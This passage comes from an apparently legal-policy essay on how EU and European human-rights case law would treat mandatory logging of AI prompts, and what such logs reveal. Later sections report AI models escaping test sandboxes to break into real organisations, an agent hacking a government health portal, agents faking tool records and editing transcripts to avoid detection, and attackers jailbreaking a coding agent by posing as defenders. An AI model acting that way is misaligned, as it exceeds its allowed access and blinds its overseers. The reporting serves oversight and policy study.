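The two laws differ most in the purposes they allow. The ePrivacy Directive permits exceptions for national security, defence, public security, fighting crime and preventing unauthorised use of the communications system. In paragraph 112 of *La Quadrature du Net I*, the Court called this list exhaustive and said that a measure must genuinely and strictly pursue one of the listed aims.

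Article 23 of the GDPR adds several other aims, including the protection of other people's rights, the enforcement of civil claims, regulatory supervision and "other important objectives of general public interest". If a legislature wanted logs so that patients could sue over dangerous advice from a medical chatbot, it would struggle to find a basis for that in the ePrivacy Directive, but Article 23 would allow that aim.

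A permitted aim is not enough by itself, because the Court requires a more important aim for a more serious interference. It has not yet ranked most of the additional aims in Article 23. If fighting serious crime cannot justify keeping everyone's call records, helping people bring civil claims is unlikely to justify keeping everyone's prompts. The additional aims are more useful for justifying narrower logs, such as a record of which version of the medical chatbot gave which advice, kept without the patient's name.

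### National laws and EU laws

A national logging law would have to comply with both the GDPR and the Charter, and national courts would have to set it aside if it did not. It also might not bind the main AI companies. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the CJEU held that the E-Commerce Directive bars a member state from imposing general duties on online services established in another member state, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all serve European users through Irish companies. A government could reply that logging is a data protection matter, which the directive leaves to other laws, but the logging law would then be judged under the GDPR and the hosting ruling.

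An EU regulation would avoid some of these difficulties. It would have the same rank as the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive and could make exceptions to both, so a challenger would have to rely on the Charter. The Court struck down the 2006 directive even though it had the same rank, but it has been more lenient outside telecoms. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it upheld an EU directive under which airlines pass passengers' booking data to the authorities. The authorities could keep data on everyone flying into or out of the EU for six months, but could keep it for the full five years only where objective evidence linked a passenger to a risk of terrorism or serious crime.

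Of the Court's decisions, the airline case best supports an EU-wide log kept for a limited time. But the Court accepted a connection between air travel and the crimes in question, and a general chatbot has no comparable link with any particular crime. A booking also relates to one journey, whereas some people use a chatbot every day.

### National security

The 2020 rulings held that EU law covers the duties states impose on telecom companies for national security. This should also apply to AI companies, because the GDPR governs a company's processing of personal data even when a public authority has ordered it.

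Many governments want to change this. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) explain in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that member states might try to exclude national security retention from the planned retention law, the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR together. Because the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, it would then cover fewer national security retention measures.

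If the exclusion of national security from EU law applied, an order to log everyone's AI use on that basis might have to satisfy only the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The ECtHR could still review the order. Some legal scholars think the CJEU could also do so indirectly, on the ground that mass surveillance interferes with the free movement rules in the EU treaties, but others reject this.

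### Logs that companies choose to keep

The retention judgments are rulings on laws, so they do not directly prohibit a company from keeping logs for its own reasons. Google's choice to store Gemini API traffic for 55 days, for example, has to satisfy the GDPR's ordinary rules on legal grounds and storage periods.

Classifying an AI service as an electronic communications service might change a company's voluntary logging more than it would change the limits on a government's logging law. If a court decided that an assistant in a messaging app was such a service, its operator could no longer rely on legitimate interests alone to store conversations. Under the ePrivacy Directive, it would need the users' consent or a specific exception.

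According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, most member states let authorities access data that companies hold for commercial reasons, sometimes under looser conditions than for records the law requires them to keep. In Portugal, investigators can generally obtain data that telecom companies keep under the retention law only for serious or telephone-related crimes. For some computer metadata held for commercial purposes, an ordinary offence is enough. If that rule covers AI companies' account records, police could obtain a voluntary log more easily than a compulsory one.

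A law can also authorise logging without requiring it. Belgium's 2022 retention law requires communications companies to keep traffic and location data in some cases and permits it in others, to detect fraud and security breaches. The law is now before the CJEU in *Académie Fiscale*. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, proposed finding several of the law's rules contrary to EU law. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he objected partly because companies could in some circumstances decide for themselves which data they needed and extend the retention period.

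If the judges agree, a legislature could not avoid review by telling AI companies to keep whatever logs they thought necessary for safety. The legislature itself would have to specify which data to keep and for how long.

Szpunar's opinion could also help governments. He suggested allowing blanket retention of traffic and location data if watertight separation prevents anyone from combining the categories. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, urge the Court not to follow him, arguing that he would weaken privacy standards to make them easier to apply. Both belong to digital rights groups, and a member of European Digital Rights, Berthélémy's network, is among those challenging the Belgian law. The opinion does not bind the judges, but if they adopted his approach, the hosting ruling would be a reason to extend it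 to companies under the GDPR, since that ruling ties the limits for those companies to the limits for telecom providers.

### Logs without personal data

The case law does not apply when a log contains nothing about an identifiable person. For example, a sawmill might use an AI system to grade boards from photographs and record each image, the grade, the model version and the time. A law could require the mill to keep those records for years without raising any of the issues in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The mill could still object to the cost or to the exposure of trade secrets, but those are much weaker grounds for striking down a law.

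Conversation logs are harder to remove from the GDPR's scope. Deleting the account name is not enough if the prompt mentions a landlord's name and address. Even the sawmill's log could become personal data if only one employee worked each shift and the times revealed how quickly that person worked.

Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that data labelled with a code instead of a name may be personal for a company that can link the code to someone, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. If a developer receives only a code for each of a bank's customers, a log of times and model versions might therefore not be personal data for that developer. The bank can identify the customers, so it would still have to treat its own copy as personal data. This argument would rarely work for full prompts, because people include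 so many facts about themselves and others in them.

### The planned EU retention law

The European Commission does not appear to have published its proposal for a new retention law by early December 2026. It had planned to finish assessing the options in the first quarter of 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath reported in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that the assessment was still unpublished and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain.

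Later that month, justice ministers meeting in Dublin gave the Commission political direction on its "forthcoming proposal", according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention*. On 20 November, Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

There is therefore no draft to check for AI services. The Commission's 2025 consultation was fairly narrow. Digital Policy Alert describes it as covering electronic communications providers and metadata such as subscriber details, IP addresses and device location. The expert group wanted to go much further and cover service providers of any kind, and many governments share its ambition. The Council of the EU's summary of their views, *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), records that most wanted the "broadest possible scope of application" and the option of adding services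 later as technology and markets change.

Governments suggested including hosting and cloud storage companies, VPN providers, gaming platforms, taxi and food delivery services, and car manufacturers. The summary does not mention AI services. Some of its categories, particularly hosting and cloud storage, could still cover them, and a legislature could add chatbots to an adaptable list without renegotiating the whole law.

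Several governments want the new law to cover at least the same services as the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. Since August 2026, that regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to preserve or produce electronic evidence. It covers online services that store or process data for their users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chatbot that saves years of conversations might qualify, while an API that deletes everything after answering would not. If the new law copied this wording, a company's duty to keep logs could depend on how much it already stored.

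Even a law that named chatbots might not require companies to keep the content of conversations. According to the Council's summary, governments want user identity data, IP addresses and communications metadata, "with content data clearly excluded". An AI company under such a law might have to record that an account used its chatbot at 21:14 from a particular IP address, but not that the user asked for help with a landlord. That record could help police identify a suspect once they had found a harmful conversation by other means, but it would be little help in finding out why an AI system had misbehaved.

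The law might exempt business services. According to González Vidal and Mildebrath, Microsoft has asked the Commission to limit the law to subscriber and traffic data that providers already hold, and to consider exempting small companies and providers that serve other businesses. Such an exemption could exclude much API traffic and many of the agents that companies run through APIs.

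## Are prompts and outputs better protected than phone records?

The telecom judgments concerned metadata. A log of prompts and outputs also records what people said. The CJEU has held that some laws intrude so deeply on the content of communications that no aim can justify them. If a compulsory AI log were such a law, a court could strike it down without weighing its benefits.

### A limit that no aim can outweigh

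Courts decided most of the retention cases on strict necessity, which requires them to weigh a law's harm to privacy against its aim. The Charter separately requires a law to respect the essence of a right. If a court finds that a law takes away that essence, the government cannot justify the law by showing that it would solve murders or prevent an attack.

The idea owes much to German constitutional law, and scholars disagree about whether it adds anything. Some think every right has an untouchable core, which courts can identify without balancing. Others think a law that destroys a right would fail the balancing test badly anyway, so a separate test is redundant.

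*The Essence of the Fundamental Rights to Privacy and Data Protection* (*German Law Journal*, 2019) defends a separate test for breaches of a right's essence, but only for extreme cases. A court would first ask whether the law makes the right impossible to exercise or calls its existence into question. It would then ask whether any legitimate public interest could override the interference and, if so, return to balancing. Under this proposal, a logging law meant to fight crime would almost never breach the essence of privacy, because fighting crime is a legitimate interest. The CJEU has instead looked mainly at what kind of data the authorities could see.

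### Where the CJEU drew the line

In paragraph 39 of *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not allow anyone to learn the content of communications. In paragraph 40, the Court reached the same conclusion about the right to data protection because the directive required companies to follow certain data security rules. An AI logging law could include similar security rules, but a log of prompts would necessarily include content.

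A year later, in *Schrems* (2015), now usually called *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice found a breach. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had complained that Facebook's Irish company sent his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could search it in bulk, as Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed. The Court declared invalid the European Commission decision that had allowed the transfers by finding US protection adequate. It held in paragraph 94 that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

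Paragraph 93, which is almost as important for AI logs, concerns laws that authorise the storage of all the personal data of everyone whose data goes to the United States. The Court said that such laws go beyond what is strictly necessary, but did not say that they compromise the essence of privacy. Across the two paragraphs, the Court seems to treat mass storage as a matter for balancing, and only mass access to content as a breach of the essence. But paragraph 93 refers to personal data in general, so it does not settle how the Court would treat a duty to store everyone's conversations.

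In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016), the Court reasoned that a national retention law left the essence of privacy intact because it did not permit the *retention* of content, whereas in *Digital Rights Ireland* it had referred to learning the content. Opponents of a compulsory AI log would rely on the 2016 wording. That wording explains why a metadata law passes the essence test, but it does not follow that every law about content fails it.

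### The Russian law that made companies keep messages

The ECtHR has reviewed a law that did require companies to store content. Russia's Information Act applies to "Internet communication organisers", meaning anyone who runs systems for receiving, sending, delivering or processing electronic communications online. Rules introduced in July 2016 required them to store, in Russia, the content of all users' communications for six months and the related metadata for a year. The duty covered text, voice, images, sound and video.

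The companies also had to give law enforcement and security services the data, and anything needed to decrypt it, in circumstances specified by law. Another order required them to install equipment that the FSB, Russia's security service, could access remotely at any time.

Russia added the messaging app Telegram to its register of these companies in June 2017. Two weeks later, the FSB demanded technical information to help it decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused. The six users had switched on "secret chats", which only the sender and recipient can read, and the company said it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. One court fined Telegram and another ordered the app blocked, but it continued to work in Russia.

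Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the FSB's demand together with 34 other people. The Russian courts dismissed the case without examining it fully, holding that the demand did not affect the applicants' rights. Podchasov then applied to the European Court of Human Rights. Russia argued there that any interception needed a court's authorisation, and that Podchasov could not show that the security services had collected anything about him.

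In *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to private life. It held that storing Podchasov's messages interfered with this right whether or not an official ever read them. The state was responsible for the interference because its law had obliged a private company to store the messages. The judges were "struck by the extremely broad duty of retention", which covered all users without requiring any suspicion and had no limits on place, period or category of person.

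The safeguards on access were inadequate too. Russian authorities did not have to show the company a court's authorisation, and the FSB's direct connection made it technically possible to access data without obtaining one. The ECtHR also found the decryption duty disproportionate when applied to end-to-end encrypted messages. Russia had offered nothing to refute the evidence that compliance would weaken security for every user.

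The European Court of Human Rights held that the law impaired the essence of the right in so far as it gave authorities generalised access to content "without sufficient safeguards". The court repeated this finding in a later Russian case, *Vorobyev and Others*.

The CJEU did not include the words about safeguards in paragraph 94 of *Schrems I*. Those words suggest that, in Strasbourg, a law with good safeguards might leave the essence of privacy intact even if it gave the state broad access to content. This would fit *Big Brother Watch*, in which the ECtHR accepted bulk interception. On the same day in 2021, the court decided *Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden*, about a Swedish system for intercepting cross-border communications, including their content. *Mass surveillance* (2025), a factsheet from the court's registry and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, explains that the court found most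 of the system acceptable but ruled against Sweden because of three shortcomings, including the lack of an effective review afterwards.

*Podchasov* does not establish that compulsory storage of content always breaches the essence of privacy. The ECtHR considered storage, direct access and decryption together, and its finding on the essence concerned access. An AI logging law that required a warrant, gave the state no direct access and left encryption intact would be much easier to defend than the Russian law.

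### The case against a blanket log of prompts

Opponents of a blanket duty could still use these judgments to argue that it fails before any balancing begins. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that metadata retention passed the essence test because it did not include content, but prompts and outputs are content. In *Tele2*, the Court also observed that companies retain data under such laws only so that authorities can obtain it when necessary. On this view, a law that makes companies store every conversation so that the state can read any of them gives the state generalised access to content, which cannot be justified under *Schrems I*.

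This argument would make the biggest difference in national security cases, the only ones in which the CJEU accepts blanket retention of traffic and location data. If a blanket log of prompts breached the essence of privacy, even a real terrorist threat could not justify it under the Charter. The argument matters less when the aim is to fight crime, because blanket retention of metadata already fails the strict necessity test.

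### Is storage by a company the same as access by the state?

The argument is weakest where it infers generalised access from storage. Suppose a law made AI companies keep every conversation for 30 days but let police open an account's log only with a judge's order. The police might read a few hundred conversations out of many millions. Judges in European countries already authorise phone taps and searches of email accounts, so access to content in an individual case does not breach the essence of privacy. EU financial rules also make investment firms record some calls with clients, which suggests a duty to store content can be lawful, at least for one kind of conversation in one industry.

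Opponents can reply that nobody would know in advance whose conversations the police might open, so everyone would have to live with the possibility. *Podchasov* supports them in part, because the ECtHR treated storage as an interference even without access. But the court then examined whether the safeguards were adequate, which it would not have needed to do if storing content were always unlawful.

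The government has the better argument here, provided the company really controls the log and a judge approves each request. The argument from essence is much stronger if the authorities can search the whole log themselves.

Automated scanning is a harder case. In 2022 the EU was considering a law to make online services detect child sexual abuse, including attempts to solicit children. In a joint opinion on the proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, considered measures that give authorities generalised access to content to detect solicitation "more likely to affect the essence" of the rights to private life and data protection. The European Court of Human Rights quoted that opinion in *Podchasov*. If an AI law made companies check every prompt on the state's behalf and report the matches, opponents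 could raise the same objection even if the companies immediately deleted everything else.

The table gives the likely result under the essence test alone. A law that passes this test may still fail the strict necessity test.

| What the law requires | Breach of the essence of privacy? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies give authorities a copy of all conversations or a direct connection to them | Probably | Generalised access to content, as in *Schrems I* and *Podchasov* |
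| Companies scan all conversations for the authorities and report matches | Uncertain | A machine examines everyone's content, but officials see only part of it |
| Companies keep all conversations, and a judge approves access to each account | Probably not | Access is individual, although storage is general |
| Companies keep metadata only | No, under current case law | No content, as in *Digital Rights Ireland* |

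### Does it matter that the provider takes part in the conversation?

A government could also point out that a phone company carries other people's conversations, while an AI developer receives messages meant for its own system and must process them to answer. In *Tele2*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the confidentiality of communications binds everyone "other than users". If the developer is the other party to the conversation, it does not seem to breach confidentiality by knowing what the user wrote.

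This reply is more convincing for logs that a company keeps by choice than for logs the law requires. A doctor hears everything a patient says in a consultation and may take notes. A law that made every doctor record consultations word for word, in case the police wanted them later, would still intrude deeply on patients' privacy. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life as well as communications, so a chatbot user can rely on it without proving that a chatbot is like a telephone. The reply also doesn't cover other people the user mentions. The tenant who asks for a firm letter shares facts about a landlord who has never dealt with the AI company.

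The user's agreement may not help the government either. Soon after *Schrems I*, a post on Inforrm, a media law blog, raised the questions of whether "content" covers services other than email and what happens if users consent to monitoring. The post mentions a New York court that treated acceptance of the terms of AOL, an internet company, as consent to searches of email attachments for child abuse images. But under the GDPR, consent must be freely given. A user who had to accept the log or give up every AI service covered by the law would have little real choice.

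### Is content more sensitive than metadata?

The CJEU has called metadata profiles "no less sensitive" than content, which casts doubt on the distinction between the two. The ECtHR agreed in *Big Brother Watch* that collecting metadata is not necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, and said that courts should assess the interception of both against the same safeguards. A government could argue that if the two are equally sensitive, content should not have a special rule.

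*The Essence of the Fundamental Rights to Privacy and Data Protection* similarly criticizes the CJEU for assuming that access to content is the more serious intrusion, without explaining why it should count as a different kind of intrusion that can never be justified. A month of location data can reveal more about someone than a month of routine messages.

But this objection would not much help a government that wanted to log prompts. If the CJEU dropped the special rule for content, prompts would have the same protection as phone records, and the Court does not allow blanket retention of those to fight crime. If it decided instead that large collections of metadata can also breach the essence of privacy, governments would have even less room to require logging.

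In practice, prompts also often include the user's reasons, whereas an investigator with phone records has to infer why someone called a clinic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, gives the examples "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship". A chatbot's follow-up questions may draw out details that the user had not planned to mention.

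### What people tell chatbots

How far a log would intrude on privacy depends on what people type. According to Christakis, users routinely share health information, details of their relationships and professional secrets. He cites research finding that people confide in chatbots at least as readily as in other people, partly because they feel anonymous and expect no judgement.

People send ChatGPT many intimate messages, even though these are a small share of the total. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers on a sample of about a million conversations from consumer accounts. They found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, a category that leaves out most health questions. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so this share would amount to roughly 340 million a week.

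Private details also turn up in ordinary tasks. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), one of the studies that Christakis cites, Mireshghallah and colleagues analysed real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They found information that could identify someone in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. They also found detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug use, which a search for names and addresses would miss. A log could therefore still be very revealing after a company removed the obvious identifiers.

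These findings suggest that a blanket log of prompts would be at least as intrusive as the phone records in the telecom cases, but not that every AI log would be. Logs of a translated private letter and of an agent checking warehouse stock both record content, but only the letter is likely to reveal much about anyone's private life.

### Would people ask less if they expected a log?

Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to receive information as well as to express opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a political movement or a sexually transmitted disease is using the freedom to receive information, much like a reader in a library. The CJEU's concern that people communicate less freely when companies keep their metadata seems stronger when the record contains the question itself. In *Tele2*, the Court added that keeping data without telling users would probably make them feel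 under constant surveillance.

The courts have not required statistical proof that people censor themselves. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the CJEU found it enough that an effect on expression was "not inconceivable". The ECtHR took a similar approach in *Klimova and Others v. Russia* (2025). Security services had collected data about a woman's social media account and an online community she ran, for proceedings against her for "promoting homosexuality among minors". The ECtHR held that collecting so much personal data, some of it sensitive, over a long period could have a chilling effect, discouraging people from speaking freely.

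The evidence that logging changes what people ask chatbots is much weaker than the evidence that people confide in chatbots. Christakis writes that uncertainty about confidentiality makes some users censor themselves and others disclose too much, but his study compares companies' policies and interfaces and does not measure users' behaviour. EFF predicts that people would hold back without privacy protections, but gives no data.

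Older research on internet use offers some indirect support. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the press began publishing Snowden's revelations about US surveillance. Visits fell by about 20%, which suggests that publicity about surveillance can discourage people from looking up lawful information. However, the study could not establish why each reader stayed away, and reading about terrorism differs from asking a chatbot for help with a divorce.

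Other evidence suggests that many people would carry on as before. The conversations in *Trust No Bot* came from WildChat, a collection whose contributors let researchers record their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. They still disclosed private facts. But they had volunteered, and sharing a chat with researchers is not the same as knowing that the police might read it.

Many users may also not understand the risk well enough to respond to it. Christakis cites a study by Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. Publicity about a new logging law could change that. If it did not, people would keep confiding in chatbots and the logs would contain more of their secrets, so a government could not treat the lack of self-censorship as evidence that the law did little harm.

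Blanket logging of AI prompts and outputs can affect some users' expression regardless of how they feel about surveillance. A journalist who asks a chatbot to translate an interview, for example, may put a confidential source's words into the log. In *Big Brother Watch*, the ECtHR held that once it becomes apparent that intercepted material contains confidential journalistic information, the authorities need approval from a judge or another independent decision-maker to continue storing and examining it. With a blanket AI log, the company would store the interview automatically, probably before anyone noticed what it contained.

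## What do logs show that investigators cannot learn otherwise?

A court applying the strict necessity test needs some idea of how useful a log is. European judges have so far demanded little proof. In *Škoberne*, the ECtHR conceded that the value of tracing phone traffic "has not been demonstrated by any empirical data", yet had "no doubt" that it could be considerable. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that neither European court has cited quantitative evidence in its retention judgments. Courts may give a government defending prompt logs less benefit of the doubt, because these logs would intrude more on privacy than phone traffic data and police don't have decades of experience with them.

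Investigators can use an inference log to detect problems, reconstruct what a system did, attribute an act to someone, or audit many records for a pattern such as discrimination. They can often reconstruct events without knowing anyone's name, as with the furniture shop's agent, and they can often attribute an act without reading the prompts or outputs. Detection and auditing are the hardest uses to reconcile with the case law because they need records from many users, including people who have done nothing wrong.

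### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The exercises required the models to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

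The transcripts contained the instructions, the model's written reasoning and each action it took. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so it was online. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

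Some of this left traces elsewhere. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the security company may have had server logs. But nobody could have learned from those traces that the attacker was an AI model taking a test, or why it had acted. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it published a harsher assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the saved transcript and changed the evidence it saw, an experiment nobody could have run from a victim's server logs. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge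 possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Among them was a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that remained, and found nothing else of similar severity.

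This is probably the best public evidence that stored AI records can reveal harm that nobody else has noticed. It supports logging what AI systems do, but offers very little support for logging what the public asks them. The incidents took place in the company's own tests, on infrastructure with no access to customer data, so a law requiring developers to keep such transcripts would raise few of the privacy problems in the telecom cases. It might raise some, because one intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, parts of which could end up in a transcript.

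### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found a similar incident by the same method. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of public models. After it failed to get non-public data from one government body, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

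OpenAI's security team came across the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

Security testers helped the agency confirm the weakness in its portal without OpenAI's log. But such a test shows only that someone could get in. To find out what this visitor took, investigators needed either the agent's transcript or detailed server logs. The agency seems not to have noticed the visit until OpenAI wrote to it, so in practice the investigation began with the transcript.

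OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the message went unread until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). A retention duty would not have shortened any of these delays, though a duty to report incidents might have.

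### An attack made of ordinary requests

Most public evidence of misuse by customers comes from the companies' own reports. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, a programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. They told the model it was doing defensive work for a security firm and divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine individually.

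A victim's own logs might have exposed one of these intrusions, but only the provider could see the same operators working on many targets and estimate that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The attribution to a state is harder to assess, because prompts rarely identify a government by themselves and Anthropic did not publish the logs. Outsiders therefore have to take much of that finding on trust.

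A provider needs some history to catch an attack of this kind. Suppose the odds that a given account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest security engineer to send each of the account's requests. After one request, the odds are 1.5 to 10,000, far too low to justify blocking the account. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds reach about 1 to 3 after 20 requests and about 19 to 1 after 30. A checker that keeps no history starts again from 1 to 10,000 at every request.

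Real requests are not independent. An engineer who asks for one network-scanning script will often ask for another, so a real history adds less than these figures suggest. Attackers can also spread the work over several accounts, which the provider has to link through payment details, IP addresses or similarly worded prompts.

A provider could record the history without archiving everyone's prompts, by keeping a running risk score for each account and deleting the text. But that would leave little evidence for the provider to check whether the score was right, or for a wrongly suspected engineer to contest it.

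### A warning that stayed inside the company

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in a shooting connected with a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025. It said after the attack that it had considered telling the Canadian police at the time, but had not seen signs of credible or imminent planning.

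In this case, the company detected the conversations long before the event and considered them serious enough for a ban. It did not pass them on because, under its own rules, it had no reason to. Keeping those conversations for longer, or keeping everyone else's, would not have changed that decision.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, which reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). Mark Follman, the journalist who obtained some of the conversations, quotes the chatbot's advice, "Just be clever about it," in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026).

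Hardly anything except the log, or the user's own copy of it, can show what the chatbot answered. Police can often learn about an attacker's interests from other sources. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*, for example, reports on official documents about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The chatbot's answers matter to the families and others now suing OpenAI, and to the Canadian government, which wants explanations from the company, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

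A lower threshold for referrals would have alerted the police to this user, but also to many others. Suppose one user in ten million is planning an attack, and a company's checks wrongly flag one user in 10,000. The police would then receive about a thousand reports on harmless people, such as novelists and angry teenagers, for each real attacker. Human reviewers can remove many of these reports, but they have to read private conversations to do so. There seem to be no published figures on how often companies' warnings to the police prove right, so outsiders cannot tell where the threshold should be.

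### Looking for discrimination

A single record will rarely reveal discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. Among 50 applicants of each sex, it would pick about 15 men and 10 women, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Among 500 of each, it would pick about 150 men and 100 women, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. A rejected woman who has only her own letter cannot make that comparison.

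Investigators can test the tool without logs by sending it pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which requires no real person's data. This works well for the version in use on the day of the test, but it cannot show what last year's version did or which applicants lost an interview because of it.

An audit log could be much narrower than a chat log. It would need to record the tool's version, the facts the tool relied on, the result and the characteristic being checked for discrimination, but no names unless the aim was to compensate people. It could also cover only a sample, as Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT did. However, checking for racial discrimination requires data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data.

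### How long does discovery take?

The length of any retention duty depends on how old the records are when someone first needs them. The AI cases vary widely.

| Case | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected or the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | By September 2026 |
| Three other Claude models, in tests | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026, though it could not at first reach one victim |
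| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Under way in September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Over the following ten days or so |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 10 February 2026 | June 2025, when it banned the account | After the attack |

In the Medicare case and the oldest of the Claude cases, a log kept for only 30 days would have been gone before anyone looked. But the delays mostly reflect when somebody decided to search, and companies that read their logs promptly need to keep fewer of them for long. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents within two days. It has acknowledged that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught these behaviours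 when the company tried them on the incidents.

Police face the same question with phone records. *Study on the retention of electronic communications non-content data* (Dupont, Cilli and colleagues, 2020) examined ten EU countries for the European Commission. In Estonia, where the law required retention, 62% of requests in 2018 were for data up to six months old, and 26% were for data between nine and twelve months old. In Germany, which did not enforce such a duty, 63% of requests in 2017 were for data less than a month old.

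These figures do not measure need very well, since police seldom ask for data they know the companies have deleted. The interviews are more informative. German investigators of theft and robbery did not regard the lack of compulsory retention as a fundamental problem, because victims usually discover those crimes within a day. Investigators of online crime found the short retention periods harmful, and one described a cyberattack that went undetected for two years until the attackers activated ransomware. Break-ins by AI agents look more like these online crimes.

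### Logs that did not help

OpenAI's summer incidents also show that logs achieve little when nobody acts on them. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar wrote that its agents first got through its internet boundary on 26 May. He said its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued both times. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

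The records were not wholly reliable either. According to Casar, investigators found that agents had faked records of their own tool use and had tried to alter transcript logs to avoid detection. A log that the system under investigation can edit is weak evidence, however long the company keeps it. Phone companies never had this problem with call records. Legislators who wanted logs for accountability would have to require storage that the AI system cannot overwrite.

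Monitors can also fail when the log is accurate. Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced them too.

In another case, OpenAI apparently knew that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site, but confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them.

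The same archives did not prevent the harm, but they later helped to explain it. CTech, a technology news site, carried a Reuters report that OpenAI and outside experts were going through log data from earlier in the year to reconstruct what had happened.

### Does telecom retention reduce crime?

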